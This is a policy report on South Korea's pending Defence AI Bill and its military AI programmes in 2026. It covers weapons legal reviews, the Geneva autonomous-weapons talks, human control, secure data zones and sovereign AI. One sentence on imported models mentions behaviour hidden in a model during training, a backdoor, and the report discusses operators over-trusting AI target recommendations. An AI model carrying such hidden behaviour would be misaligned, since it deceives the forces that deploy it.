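South Korea has a binding duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which it ratified in 1982. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Under Article 6 of South Korea's constitution, treaties have the same effect as domestic law, so the duty exists whether or not the Assembly passes the Defence AI Bill. The Protocol does not specify who should conduct the review or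 how, and a state need not publish the result.

For a conventional missile, the reviewing lawyers first check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as treaties ban chemical weapons. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target. Much of the evidence comes from test data on accuracy and blast radius. The lawyers can approve the missile, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as not firing it into towns. The missiles that reach the troops are, for practical purposes, the same as the one the lawyers assessed.

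AI makes almost every step of this review harder. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Goussac and Boulanin (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), points out that the Protocol defines neither "new" nor "weapon, means or method of warfare". Take software that marks possible missile launchers in drone images. If it only alerts an operator, a lawyer could class it as a surveillance tool that needs no review. If it passes the coordinates to an armed drone, it is clearly part of a weapon. The army could switch from the first use to the second by changing a connection between two systems, without altering the network that recognises launchers.

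A network retrained for snow might start to mistake fuel tankers for launchers. Because many fuel tankers are civilian, the error would affect the weapon's legal assessment as well as its accuracy. Lawyers, like testers, must therefore decide which updates need a new review. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews recommends a new one when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed. That is sensible for a new warhead, but it gives little help in deciding which of twelve software updates a year are large enough to need a review.

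The lawyers also can't simply inspect the changes. Goussac and Boulanin explain that methods for formally proving how a system will behave are hard to apply to machine learning, and that engineers often can't trace why a network produced a particular output. Developers therefore rely on simulations and field trials, which reveal only some of the possible errors, and the legal review can be no more reliable than those tests.

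One workable answer is to approve the software within stated limits. The lawyers could specify the types of target, the terrain and the highest acceptable error rate, and require a new review whenever an update or a new use goes beyond them. Somebody would have to repeat the same tests after each update and tell the lawyers when the results crossed a limit. The Defence AI Bill could require both the limits and the repeated tests.

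Even a good review procedure would leave out much of defence AI. For example, a language model that ranks possible strikes for a commander may influence who dies without legally being a weapon. The 2026 REAIM text also calls for legal reviews only of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare, so just its broader commitments on testing, judgement and record-keeping apply to such a model.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

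A separate negotiation in Geneva concerns autonomous weapons. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines these as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC objects that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

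South Korea's position has been close to that of the United States. In 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing draft articles that would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing humanitarian law, such as any designed to attack civilians. For other autonomous weapons, states would limit the targets, duration and area of an operation, train their operators and carry out legal reviews. The articles mostly spell out what humanitarian law already requires. The proposal is narrower than the ban on fully autonomous weapons that many campaigners want, but its limits on time, place and target are more concrete than anything in the 2026 REAIM text.

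An expert group worked on a common text from 2024 to 2026. The draft it discussed in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a report in ThePrint. A United Nations transcript shows that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, including elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report significantly watered down, but adds that a record number of states now want to negotiate binding rules.

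Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a claim from anonymous sources that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the session revising the text. They reportedly deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Human Rights Watch's account supports the claim that the text became weaker, but not the details of who removed what.

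On 21 November 2026 the member states agreed to start drafting rules, aiming to finish by 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and other big arms producers weakened the agreement, which does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Ziegler (2026) stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. As a member of the convention, South Korea was part of the consensus, which commits it to taking part in the drafting but not to any particular limit on its weapons.

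If the Assembly passes the Defence AI Bill soon, the Act will be in force well before the Geneva talks produce a text. The government could then put any new international rules into a presidential decree, provided the Act contains a provision on human control on which to base the decree.

### The commitments and the bill

The table compares South Korea's main commitments with the bill's published outline. "Absent" means that the outline does not mention the subject, though an article of the bill may still deal with it.

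| Commitment | Where South Korea accepted it | Defence AI Bill |
|---|---|---|
| A national framework for military AI | Call to Action, Blueprint | Met, if the bill passes |
| Care over the whole life cycle | Political Declaration, Pathways | Partly met: a stated aim, with no known duties for each stage |
| Human judgement and control | Blueprint, Pathways | Absent; probably left to decree |
| Testing before and after deployment | Political Declaration, Pathways | Absent; probably left to decree |
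| Legal review of weapons | Article 36 and three of the four endorsed texts | Absent, but the treaty duty applies anyway |
| People answer for decisions | All four endorsed texts | Partly met: the sponsors promise a minimum of accountability |
| Audit trails and incident reports | Pathways | Absent |
| Ability to switch off a failing system | Political Declaration | Absent |
| A national focal point | Pathways | Partly met outside the bill: the ministry has a chief AI officer |

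The bill is strongest on organisation. It provides for a committee, a policy centre and a plan every three years, which amount to a national framework. Few of the other 44 states that endorsed the 2026 REAIM text are likely to have put one into a statute. The bill is weakest on what someone must do before a system reaches a unit and who checks that they have done it. The new bodies could write such rules later, but nothing in the outline obliges them to, and the National Assembly would not vote on the result. The ministry has raised expectations on this point. *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026) describes the law as part of the ministry's effort to build a basis for trust in defence AI.

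Human control takes different forms in different weapons, and one advantage of leaving it to a decree is that the rules can differ too. A gun that defends a base against mortar shells has only a few seconds to react, so nobody can approve each shot. People control it in advance by deciding where, when and at what kind of object it may fire, and they can switch it off. A strike on a suspected missile launcher usually allows time for an officer to check whether the image shows a fuel tanker. A law that required human approval for every shot would make the gun useless, but one that allowed the gun's form of control for every weapon would let the army strike vehicles that nobody had looked at.

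The Act could avoid both mistakes by requiring a named official to decide, before deployment, what form of control each system needs, and to record the reasons. The official would have to consider the factors listed in the REAIM text and could later be asked to justify the decision. This would also put the bill's principle of accountability into practice. After a mistaken strike, investigators could check whether the official had chosen a suitable form of control and whether the unit had kept to it. With only a general statement that humans are responsible, the developer, the official and the commander could each blame the others.

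### The US directive on autonomous weapons

Binding rules do not always need a statute. The US defence department has regulated autonomous weapons since 2012 through an internal order, Directive 3000.09. The version of 25 January 2023, which Goussac and Boulanin used in February 2026, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Systems must undergo rigorous hardware and software verification and realistic tests, and several senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before deployment. If engineers later change a system, testers must check that its safety features still work, whereas Article 36 has no such rule for updates.

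The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior approval, and the deputy secretary can waive that approval in an urgent military need. "Appropriate levels" of judgement also need not mean that a person approves each strike. Still, the directive sets duties on most of the subjects in the table, and South Korea's defence minister could issue a similar order at any time. The directive has also stayed in force through several changes of president. That weakens the argument that only a statute can last, although Defence Innovation 4.0, the Yoon government's modernisation programme, shows that South Korean plans do not always outlast a change of president.

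An internal order can still weaken without anyone repealing it. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. It emphasised that Replicator would follow the directive and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. According to Goussac and Boulanin's SIPRI report, however, it is unclear how officials can apply that guidance on such short timetables, and public documents do not resolve the tension between speed and thorough review. South Korea's faster procedure for approving weapons requirements, due to start in July 2026, could raise the same difficulty.

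In 2026 several members of Congress tried to put such rules into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would let AI support human judgement but not replace it in decisions with grave consequences, including nuclear targeting and support for lethal targeting. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive statutory framework for American military AI. In July, three House members from both parties proposed requiring humans to make the final decision when the military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

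The US Senate's version of the annual defence bill offers the closest parallel to the Korean debate. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions in the bill on human judgement and responsibility. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the same provisions largely endorse lethal autonomous weapons and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The senators evidently saw no contradiction between legal duties and rapid adoption. Boo Seung-chan's contrast between a supportive framework and regulation therefore seems too sharp, since a single law can both support military AI and regulate it.

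### Strict duties or a light framework

Most arguments about how strict a law on military AI should be do not mention the Korean bill. The SIPRI report does not mention it either, although the South Korean peace organisation PEACEMOMO translated the report into Korean. The digital rights groups objected to the defence exclusion in the AI Basic Act before the 33 lawmakers filed their bill. These arguments are still relevant to the bill, but they do not show that PEACEMOMO or the digital rights groups oppose it.

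Goussac and Boulanin base their argument on procurement, the process by which armed forces choose, buy and accept equipment. During procurement, officials make many of the choices that later determine whether soldiers can use AI responsibly, such as how an operator sees the system's output and which tests the supplier must pass. Safeguards are hard to add afterwards. The report derives three demands from states' legal duties and political promises. Before buying, officials should ask whether they could reach the same goal without AI. They should be able to check a supplier's claims independently, with their own experts or a trusted outside body. It should be clear who is responsible for each decision to buy.

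The report also recommends that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. Suppliers could then design for these requirements from the start and avoid expensive changes later. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded the research, and the report does not oppose military AI. It accepts that armed forces have good reasons to buy faster. It also acknowledges that its recommendations are difficult to carry out, because officials often lack technical expertise and companies want to protect commercial secrets.

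One argument for a light framework is that South Korea needs to adopt military AI quickly. Kwak Ki-ho, the head of the country's defence AI research institute, told an industry forum in July 2026 that adopting AI was a matter of survival, citing the wars in Ukraine and between the United States and Iran, 정 reports. At the conference Yu Yong-weon hosted that month, the Shield AI executive Eugene Choi argued that whichever side integrates the technology first will take the initiative, according to 류은주. Both were speaking about defence AI in general and did not argue against particular duties in the bill.

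The SIPRI report contains better evidence for the same view. In Ukraine, an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side finds countermeasures. The US Air Force's F-35, by contrast, took from the mid-1990s until 2011 to get from concept to first delivery. Executives from Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology companies, told a British parliamentary committee that AI products develop in weeks or months. These companies also have a commercial interest, but the experience in Ukraine supports their claim. A legal duty that added half a year to every update would leave South Korean units with outdated software.

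The usual reply is that careful checks need not take so long, and Ukraine is again the main example. Technology funded or sold through Brave1, the Ukrainian state's defence technology platform, reportedly has to pass a legal and ethical review first, even in wartime. This shows that a country at war can review weapons quickly, but not how thorough the review is. Goussac and Boulanin found few details about how it works, and Ukraine's digital ministry said in 2024 that it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence.

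Deterrence is a harder problem. Dawn reports that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would like responsible limits but fears falling behind rivals that accept none. South Korea's fear is understandable, because it has fewer soldiers every year and faces a much larger army across the border. But the argument is stronger against some duties than others. A rule that slowed the defence of a base against incoming shells could lead to deaths. A duty to test launcher-recognition software on realistic traffic would make the army stronger and a better deterrent, because it would waste fewer missiles on lorries.

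Supporters of a light law can also cite the need for secrecy. If South Korea published the acceptable error rate for its launcher-recognition software, as SIPRI's recommendation might suggest, North Korea would learn something about how many decoys it needs. This is a serious objection to publishing such numbers, but the ministry could still set thresholds and keep them in classified annexes with the test results. It could publish the kinds of tests and documents it expects, and the National Defense Committee could examine the annexes in closed session.

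A duty to test a system before deployment and after significant changes does not depend on the technology, so it would last much longer than a fixed test method. So would duties to keep records, review legality and name the person responsible. The objections about speed, secrecy and rules ageing quickly apply most strongly to detailed technical standards in the Act itself, and much less to a few short duties whose methods a decree or directive can update.

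Even short duties would each need staff, and a small company may find the paperwork harder than a large contractor does. Officers who fear blame might also avoid a useful system. But a general principle of accountability without a procedure may worry them more, since they can't know in advance what would count as sufficient care. An officer who can produce a test report and a recorded decision has a better defence than one who can only say that the software seemed reliable.

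Independent testing would be the hardest duty to meet, because suppliers know their own products best and the armed services are in a hurry to use them. Goussac and Boulanin warn that closer cooperation with suppliers can let industry shape what the military thinks it needs. A strict duty to test would not prevent this influence if the developer ran the tests. If the Assembly gave the task to the proposed research institute, it would need enough specialists who do not also build the systems.

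## What the defence ministry built while the bill was pending, January to December 2026

In 2026 the defence ministry went ahead with AI work that did not require the bill. Its new AI offices started work on 2 January, 25 days before the 33 lawmakers filed the Defence AI Bill. By December, companies could work with military data at new sites, 20 projects to adapt civilian AI were under way, and the ministry had published plans for a platform to train models on military secrets.

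### The assistant minister and the AI planning bureau

The ministry announced its reorganisation on 19 December 2025 and allowed a week for comments. The cabinet approved it on 30 December, according to MLex's *South Korea to restructure defense ministry to drive military AI adoption* (2025), and it took effect on 2 January 2026. It created a post of assistant minister, the ministry's first since 2006, according to Ji's *South Korean Defence Ministry to restore North Korea policy division* (2025). The assistant minister helps the minister and vice minister oversee AI planning, force development, information systems and logistics. The reorganisation also abolished the ministry's resource management office, Asia Business Daily reports. Won Jong-dae, who had been in charge of resource management, was due to take the new post, according to AJP's *New senior post in charge of AI created at Defense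 Ministry*.

One assistant minister is therefore responsible for drones, the software on them and the network that carries their pictures. Different parts of the ministry used to handle these. The assistant minister coordinates in the minister's name but does not command the armed services, and the Defense Acquisition Program Administration, which buys the weapons, has its own head.

The Defence AI Planning Bureau, which reports to the assistant minister, grew out of an office for advanced forces formerly in the force policy bureau. Ji writes that a new division in the bureau formulates and coordinates defence AI policy, and that the plan added seven staff. Seven people can write a policy, but they could hardly also check the tests of every AI system that the army, navy and air force want to use. The ministry also made a temporary division for teaming crewed and uncrewed vehicles permanent.

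The new structure has outlasted Ahn Gyu-back, the minister who introduced it. In October, Ahn's successor, Kang Shin-chul, reported to the National Defense Committee that the ministry had finished setting up the bureau and the post. Both ministers served the same president, so this is only weak evidence that the structure would survive a change of government.

### How military data reaches developers

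South Korean law sorts military secrets into three grades by the damage a leak could do. The forces also use separate computer networks for the internet and internal office work, and run command systems on their own closed networks. Moving a file from a closed network to an open one requires permission and a check.

These rules cause more trouble for AI than for most equipment. The ministry can leave secrets out of the specification it gives a truck manufacturer, but a company training a model to recognise missile launchers needs thousands of secret pictures. The trained model can be sensitive too. Models sometimes retain details of their training data, so guarding the pictures is not enough if the company can take the model away.

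In a secure zone, developers work where the data is kept. South Korea already has civilian zones of this kind, where researchers analyse restricted data on supervised machines and take out only results that a reviewer has approved. The military zones seem to follow the same idea. A reviewer can easily check a table of averages, but a neural network is much harder to check because nobody can read its millions of numbers and see whether a secret is among them. One way around this is to allow the model to be moved only to another closed network.

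The Ministry of National Defense's talks in 2025 covered companies' access to data. According to 이종윤, the ministry told the National Defense Committee on 7 October 2026 that secure zones would operate at five "defence AX hubs" that month and that it would finish widening civilian access to data in December.

### Five planned sites

*국방부, 첫 '국방 AX 거점' 판교에 개소* (오, 2026) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services run the sites with civilian lead organisations. Each site has its own subject.

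| Site | Military side | Main subject | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangyo, south of Seoul | Army | Robots for dangerous tasks | Opened 12 October |
| Yangjae, southern Seoul | Air force | Automated target recognition | Opened 28 October |
| Busan | Navy and marines | Maritime logistics | Open by 9 November |
| Daejeon | Army | AI agents that carry out tasks in several steps | Apparently not open |
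| Yongsan, central Seoul | Joint Chiefs | Command and control with classified data | Apparently not open |

The Pangyo site, which Ajou University helps to run, works on legged robots, including humanoid ones, that could clear mines, dispose of bombs and look for dangerous chemicals. Conscripts do this work now, and few people would object to robots taking it over. According to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026), the site will collect data from machines as they operate and use it to train them. Language models can learn from existing text, but there is no comparable stock of recordings of four-legged robots crossing muddy minefields, so someone has to make them.

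The air force site opened at the Seoul AI Hub, a city-backed centre for AI companies, and will identify five projects a year until 2030, according to 이데일리's *서울시·공군, AI 국방 협력 거점 가동…2030년까지 AX 과제 연 5개 발굴* (2026). 서울Pn's *서울시가 판 펼친 ‘공군AX거점’서 K방산 경쟁력 높인다* (2026) mentions a secure data zone there and joint research with start-ups on identifying targets and drafting combat plans. These uses raise harder questions because a mistake can kill the wrong people. A start-up that designs the operator's screen in 2026 will decide part of how much control humans have before the Assembly has voted.

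The navy and marines moved into Busan's IT promotion agency. Broadcaster KNN reports that the city, the navy and the procurement agency agreed on 6 November to work together on AI for ships. The city will build infrastructure such as data centres, the navy will study how to operate the ships, and the procurement agency will support research.

On 28 September, the city of Daejeon and the army agreed to cooperate on defence AI and help local arms companies, according to the news agency 아시아뉴스통신. This seems to be the latest public step for the Daejeon site, which the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology is to support. The Joint Chiefs may have opened the Yongsan site without a ceremony because of what it will handle, but the ministry probably missed its target of having all five zones running in October.

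Hannam University in Daejeon won the job of equipping all five sites with shared AI infrastructure and overseeing its operation. It will receive 26.8 billion won over five years, according to *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정* (양, 2026). That is about 1.1 billion won (roughly US$700,000) per site per year, enough for some staff and a modest set of processors but not for training a large model from scratch. The money is formally part of a scheme for training AI specialists, which shows how much the ministry can do under an ordinary spending programme.

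### The platform for classified data

The ministry has had a shared platform for AI development since 2023, but it offered only unclassified data, such as records on supplies, staff and finance. Data from command systems and weapons is mostly secret, so developers could not use it there. In July 2026 the ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body that manages government IT projects, published preliminary specifications for an upgrade. *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용* (강성전, 2026) puts the budget at about 21.4 billion won and the duration at about 15 months from contract signing.

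The upgrade has four parts. A cloud system supplies graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. A data platform gathers records now scattered across the army, navy and air force, cleans them and lists them in a searchable catalogue. A development platform is used to train, evaluate, deploy and operate models. A single portal gives users access to all three. For secret data, users will have to prove their identity in more than one way, and the system will encrypt data in storage and in transit and keep a history of each dataset.

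That history could be the most valuable part of the platform for accountability. If software for recognising launchers starts to mistake fuel tankers for launchers, investigators could find out which pictures went into the retrained version and who added them. The 2026 REAIM text calls on states to keep such audit trails. But the platform only makes the check possible. A directive or the Defence AI Bill would still have to require developers to run an evaluation and to stop a model that fails it.

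Pooling the data also creates a risk, because a spy who gets into the shared catalogue may learn what all three services can see instead of learning about only one. Encryption and strict access rules reduce the danger, but the platform becomes a more attractive target as it becomes more useful.

A preliminary specification comes before the formal tender. Even if the ministry had signed a contract in July 2026, the 15 months of work would have lasted until October 2027. The classified platform was therefore still a plan in December 2026.

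### Systems in use and on order

The AI that soldiers could use in 2026 mostly did office work. The best-known example is Arvis, a generative AI system that the army developed itself in August 2025 and put into service in 2026. The army first showed it to the press on 28 October 2026, at the 9th Infantry Division in Goyang, which tries out new technology for other units. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can't answer it all, but South Korean Army AI cuts paperwork* that Arvis reduces paperwork and helps with training.

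Arvis replied that it had no access to the information when asked where Kim Jong-un was, and gave a similar answer when asked how to get to Pyongyang. These answers were better than confident guesses, even if they look unimpressive beside a commercial chatbot's. They do not show how often Arvis is wrong when it does answer, for example about a safety rule for a live-fire exercise. A soldier is more likely to believe a wrong answer about a regulation than one about Kim's whereabouts.

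At the same event, the army demonstrated AI that runs on a smartphone-like device worn on a soldier's chest. Because the model runs on the device, a soldier can use it without a signal, but a device that small can only hold a small model.

The ministry's computing agency, 국방전산정보원, also built a chatbot for finance staff, using its own processors and an open-source language model. By its published figure, the chatbot answered 90 per cent of test questions correctly, and the agency is aiming for 95. An error rate of one in ten may be tolerable if a clerk checks the rule before paying a travel claim, but it would be disastrous in software that sorts vehicles for an air strike.

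Combat uses were further off. In August 2026 the ministry had just chosen the companies for its "Defense AX Sprint", which will spend 40 billion won on 20 projects by 2027. The ministry plans to test proven civilian AI in military units and then spread it through the forces. Kim (2026), in *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*, describes the most prominent project, in which a group led by Samsung SDS is developing a military smartphone that controls drones from different manufacturers. At present each type of drone needs its own control equipment. The phone will also translate between Korean and American troops. Other projects turn drone footage into three-dimensional maps, simulate defences against drones, predict when equipment will wear out, analyse public sources for intelligence and help military doctors.

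These projects carry very different risks, but they share one programme and one timetable. A weather forecast and a tool that helps a soldier direct several drones should not need the same evidence before a unit receives them. The ministry could use its contracts to set different requirements for each project without a new law.

Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, created a defence unit on 1 June under its chief executive, Kim Yu-won, and presented its plans in Daejeon nine days later. *‘Defense AX’ Combines Closed Networks and Security* (Shin, 2026) describes an "AI Staff Officer" that would give a commander one account of the battle, combining text, speech, video and maps. Naver would add a structured record of military terms, doctrine and weapons so that the model uses words as officers do. A central data centre would hold the forces' data, and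 smaller ones in forward units, ships and mobile command posts would keep working when communications fail.

All this was a sales proposal, not a contract. OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, a machine-written database entry, also records an agreement between the two to develop command-and-control AI, which at most adds a research partner. An office collaboration tool from NHN, another technology company, is in wider use. The ministry adopted it in 2024, and NHN planned to extend it to 300,000 personnel in the second half of 2026. NHN's cloud division is also working under the arms company Hanwha Systems to upgrade the joint command system.

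The Agency for Defense Development chose NC AI, which grew out of a video game company, and Hyundai Rotem, a maker of tanks and trains, to develop a simulator and a modular robot for future battlefields. According to *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026), NC AI will build the "world model", a neural network that predicts how the surroundings will change when a robot acts. The robot can then practise thousands of times in simulation. A common problem is that simulated mud does not behave exactly like real mud, so a robot that never falls in simulation may still fall in the field. The project aims to narrow that gap, and data from sites such as Pangyo could help.

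### The argument for sovereign AI

오 reports that in September 2026 the ministry began a full effort to build sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing under national control, along with the data, infrastructure and legal rules it needs. According to Shin, companies now compete for defence contracts by offering closed networks, security certification and less reliance on foreign AI.

The case for domestic AI models is strongest in command systems. A foreign supplier could withdraw a model, by choice or on its government's orders. An update in the week before an exercise could change how the model ranks threats. Questions sent to a server abroad would reveal what South Korean commanders were worried about.

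But much of the danger depends on where a model runs rather than where it was made. The finance chatbot uses an open-source model on the ministry's own processors, so no outside company can switch it off or read the questions. If the model came from abroad, the ministry would still depend on foreign developers for improvements and could not rule out behaviour that someone had hidden in it during training. Those risks are acceptable for travel claims but probably not for selecting targets.

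The first drawback of sovereign AI is weaker performance. The 2023 survey of defence research put South Korea's civilian AI 2.4 years behind that of the United States. The gap may have changed since, and it varies by field. In March 2026 NC AI released a world model that nearly matched the success rate of Nvidia's Cosmos on 18 core tasks, with about a quarter of the processors that the leading global models need. The best American language models, which cost far more to train, will be harder to match.

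The models are also not fully sovereign, because the processors that train them mostly come from Nvidia, an American company. The ministry can become dependent on a domestic supplier too. Naver wants to provide the data centres, the cloud, the model and the engineers who install them at the base. If the forces' data and working habits come to depend on one company's system, the ministry will have little bargaining power when it negotiates the next contract.

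South Korean forces also have to fight alongside American ones, so their systems must exchange data. A strict preference for domestic products could make that harder and would shut out companies such as Shield AI and Anduril, whose Korean managers took part in Yu Yong-weon's conference in July. The ministry would do better to specify the control it needs. It could require that a model run on the ministry's own machines, that ministry testers be able to examine it, and that no version change without the ministry's consent. These requirements would allow some foreign products and might exclude some Korean ones.

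### The wars in Ukraine and Iran

Officials cited the wars in Ukraine and Iran to argue for faster work on military AI. In March, *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul* (Yoo, 2026) reported that South Korea felt compelled to accelerate because AI had sped up targeting, data merging and decision-making in battle. Officials also said that AI could become a strategic deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons. Kwak Ki-ho of the Agency for Defense Development cited the same two wars in July.

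The reports from these wars are good evidence that armies use AI and that it shortens the time between seeing a target and choosing it, but weaker evidence that AI decides who wins. The American forces that fought Iran also had satellites, modern aircraft and large stocks of missiles, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from theirs. Choosing targets faster also doesn't necessarily mean choosing them more accurately, and armies at war rarely publish their error rates.

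류은주 reports that at Yu's conference, Jeon Jae-hyo of Anduril's Korean branch said the United States had learned from two recent wars to buy many cheap weapons for the price of a few expensive ones. AI platforms help make them quickly, in Jeon's account, but the main lesson concerns factories and prices rather than AI. The speed of countermeasures in Ukraine is mostly a reason to update AI systems quickly, and buying one in a hurry doesn't achieve that if retraining it takes two years.

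The comparison with nuclear weapons seems wrong. An enemy can see from one test what a nuclear bomb does, and the bomb will do the same ten years later. An advantage in software is hard to demonstrate without giving it away, and the enemy may copy or counter it. North Korea's generals may well fear drones that keep flying when jammed, but that is ordinary military strength.

Kang Dong-kwan, who leads Hanwha Aerospace's drone business, gave a better reason for using AI, one that doesn't depend on a foreign war. A drone on patrol at sea may have thousands or tens of thousands of objects in view, too many for people to examine one by one. But relying on software to sort them is also dangerous. If it selects twenty ships out of ten thousand, the officer never sees the other 9,980 and may have little basis for doubting the twenty.

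Park Ji-hwan, the head of the software company ThinkforBL, also said at the conference that it could be dangerous to assume a system is safe because AI recommends and a human commander approves, since people tend to trust a machine's advice too readily. Time pressure makes this bias worse, because an officer with five seconds to decide can do little except agree. Park wanted the system to show its reasons and the alternatives, and to keep records for later audits.

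### Obstacles in 2026

**Data access.** Companies could get ordinary administrative data but seldom the battlefield records they most needed. Kwak's call to connect data faster reflected the same difficulty within government. Existing law allows the defence minister to provide secrets for technology development, so the ministry could open secure zones without a new statute. It can also issue a directive ordering the services to contribute data, but it needs money for the platform. A statute would help if another agency refused to share its data, or if the Assembly wanted to protect engineers who had followed a secure zone's rules from prosecution after a leak.

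The forces were slow to adopt smartphones for combat because they feared leaks, and cloud companies need certification and closed networks before they can compete. The minister can change the ministry's security directives, but changing rules that involve the intelligence service requires its agreement or a presidential decree. The Samsung SDS project suggests that the ministry can make exceptions faster than it can rewrite the rules, since the new phone gets its own security system and stays separate from civilian ones. An exception works for one device, but a small company cannot negotiate one for every product.

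Speakers at the July conference complained that the usual sequence of stating a requirement, developing a weapon and testing it takes too long for AI. That sequence suits technology in which the state leads and industry follows. In *국방AI 활성화는 어디서 시작해야 할까* (2026), the lawyer 이상직 recalls that the internet and satellite navigation began as American military projects and later enriched the civilian economy. With AI, the ministry is mostly trying to adopt civilian technology.

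Decrees and ministry rules set much of the procurement sequence, so the ministry could combine the early steps in 2026 by changing a rule. The AX Sprint avoids part of the delay by starting with existing products. Only the Assembly can remove a step that the procurement law itself requires, such as weapons testing, or allow a lighter version of it for small software updates.

**The forces have no common platform.** Kim Min-sung of MakinaRocks, an industrial AI company, told the conference that the forces need one system for combining data and for retraining, checking and distributing models. Without it, Kim said, each company builds its own, and a change in enemy tactics requires a dozen separate fixes. Other participants wanted a common design that would let drones from different makers work together. The classified platform should meet part of this need. It requires funding and a directive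 requiring the services to use it. The ministry can impose common technical standards on suppliers through contracts.

Cho Kyu-tae, who runs the AI laboratory of the arms company LIG D&A, said that many faults in AI systems appear only in practical trials, which are expensive. Cho asked for institutional support. To run such trials, a company mainly needs money, a training ground and a unit with time to spare.

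The government can afford these projects. Its 2027 budget proposal would raise defence spending by 8.2 per cent to 73.3 trillion won, according to 이종윤. Spending on new equipment would rise by 13.8 per cent to 22.7 trillion won, with drones and defences against them among the priorities. MLex's *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects* reports that the ministry had already asked for sharply higher AI funding in its 2026 proposal. The shared equipment for the five sites, the classified platform and the 20 Sprint projects together cost about 88 billion won over several years, equal to 0.12 per cent of the proposed defence budget for 2027.

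## The bill in the National Assembly, February to December 2026

The Defence AI Bill was apparently still before the National Assembly in early December 2026, more than ten months after the 33 lawmakers filed it. 이종윤 reported that the defence ministry told the National Defense Committee on 7 October that it would seek to have the bill enacted within the year. No later news report of a change in the bill's status was found.

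| Step | Record as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filing | 27 January, by 33 members |
| Referral to the National Defense Committee | None found, but very likely |
| Review report by the committee's expert staff | None found |
| Public hearing | None found |
| Subcommittee session | None found |
| Rival or merged bill | None found |
| Committee vote | None found |
| Vote by the full chamber | None found |

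The lack of news is better evidence against a final vote than against a referral or a staff report. Newspapers would almost certainly have covered a final vote on a law that the ministry had promised for this year, but they seldom cover the other two steps, which appear in the Assembly's bill register.

Referral to committee usually takes only days. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine amendments to the AI Basic Act that lawmakers filed between 22 June and 3 August. Seven of them were with the science committee by 7 August. So the Defence AI Bill has very probably been with its committee since February.

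Yu Yong-weon hosted the defence AI conference of 6 July in an Assembly building (류은주), but he did so as an individual member, so it does not count as the public hearing that a committee normally holds on a new law. The committee can vote to skip that hearing.

### The committee session of 14 April

Eleven weeks after the filing, the National Defense Committee passed 19 bills in one session. The Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026) describes changes to four existing laws and one new law, the Defense Semiconductor Support Act. It does not list all 19 bills, and the Defence AI Bill is not among those it names. The committee probably did not pass the bill that day, since the ministry would have had good reason to mention it. But the committee may have begun discussing the bill without voting on it, because the ministry's account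 covers only bills that passed.

Like the Defence AI Bill, the semiconductor law provides for a basic plan, a committee, surveys of the industry and support for research. The National Defense Committee wrote the law by merging two bills, which shows that the committee is willing to combine competing texts.

The ministry's account does not explain why the semiconductor law was ready first. The committee's chair, Sung Il-jong, called for its swift implementation and asked the government to find the staff and money, but he was talking about what should happen after the vote. The semiconductor bills may have been filed earlier, but the account gives no filing dates. Lawmakers may also find it easier to agree on support for an industry than on responsibility for a mistaken air strike, although nobody at the session is reported to have said so.

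Three of the other bills also affect companies that make military AI:

- An amendment to the procurement law requires the weapons-buying agency to set quality standards for each phase of a project, according to its technical complexity. The agency could use this power to set standards for AI software.
- Another bill helps smaller defence companies pay researchers and covers part of the cost of testing and evaluation.
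- A third sets a prison term of at least three years, or a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, for leaking defence technology. The threat will matter more as companies start to train models on military data.

The committee can deal with parts of defence AI by amending older laws. This is quicker, but it leaves each rule in a different statute and gives no single body an overview.

### The defence tasks in the AI Action Plan

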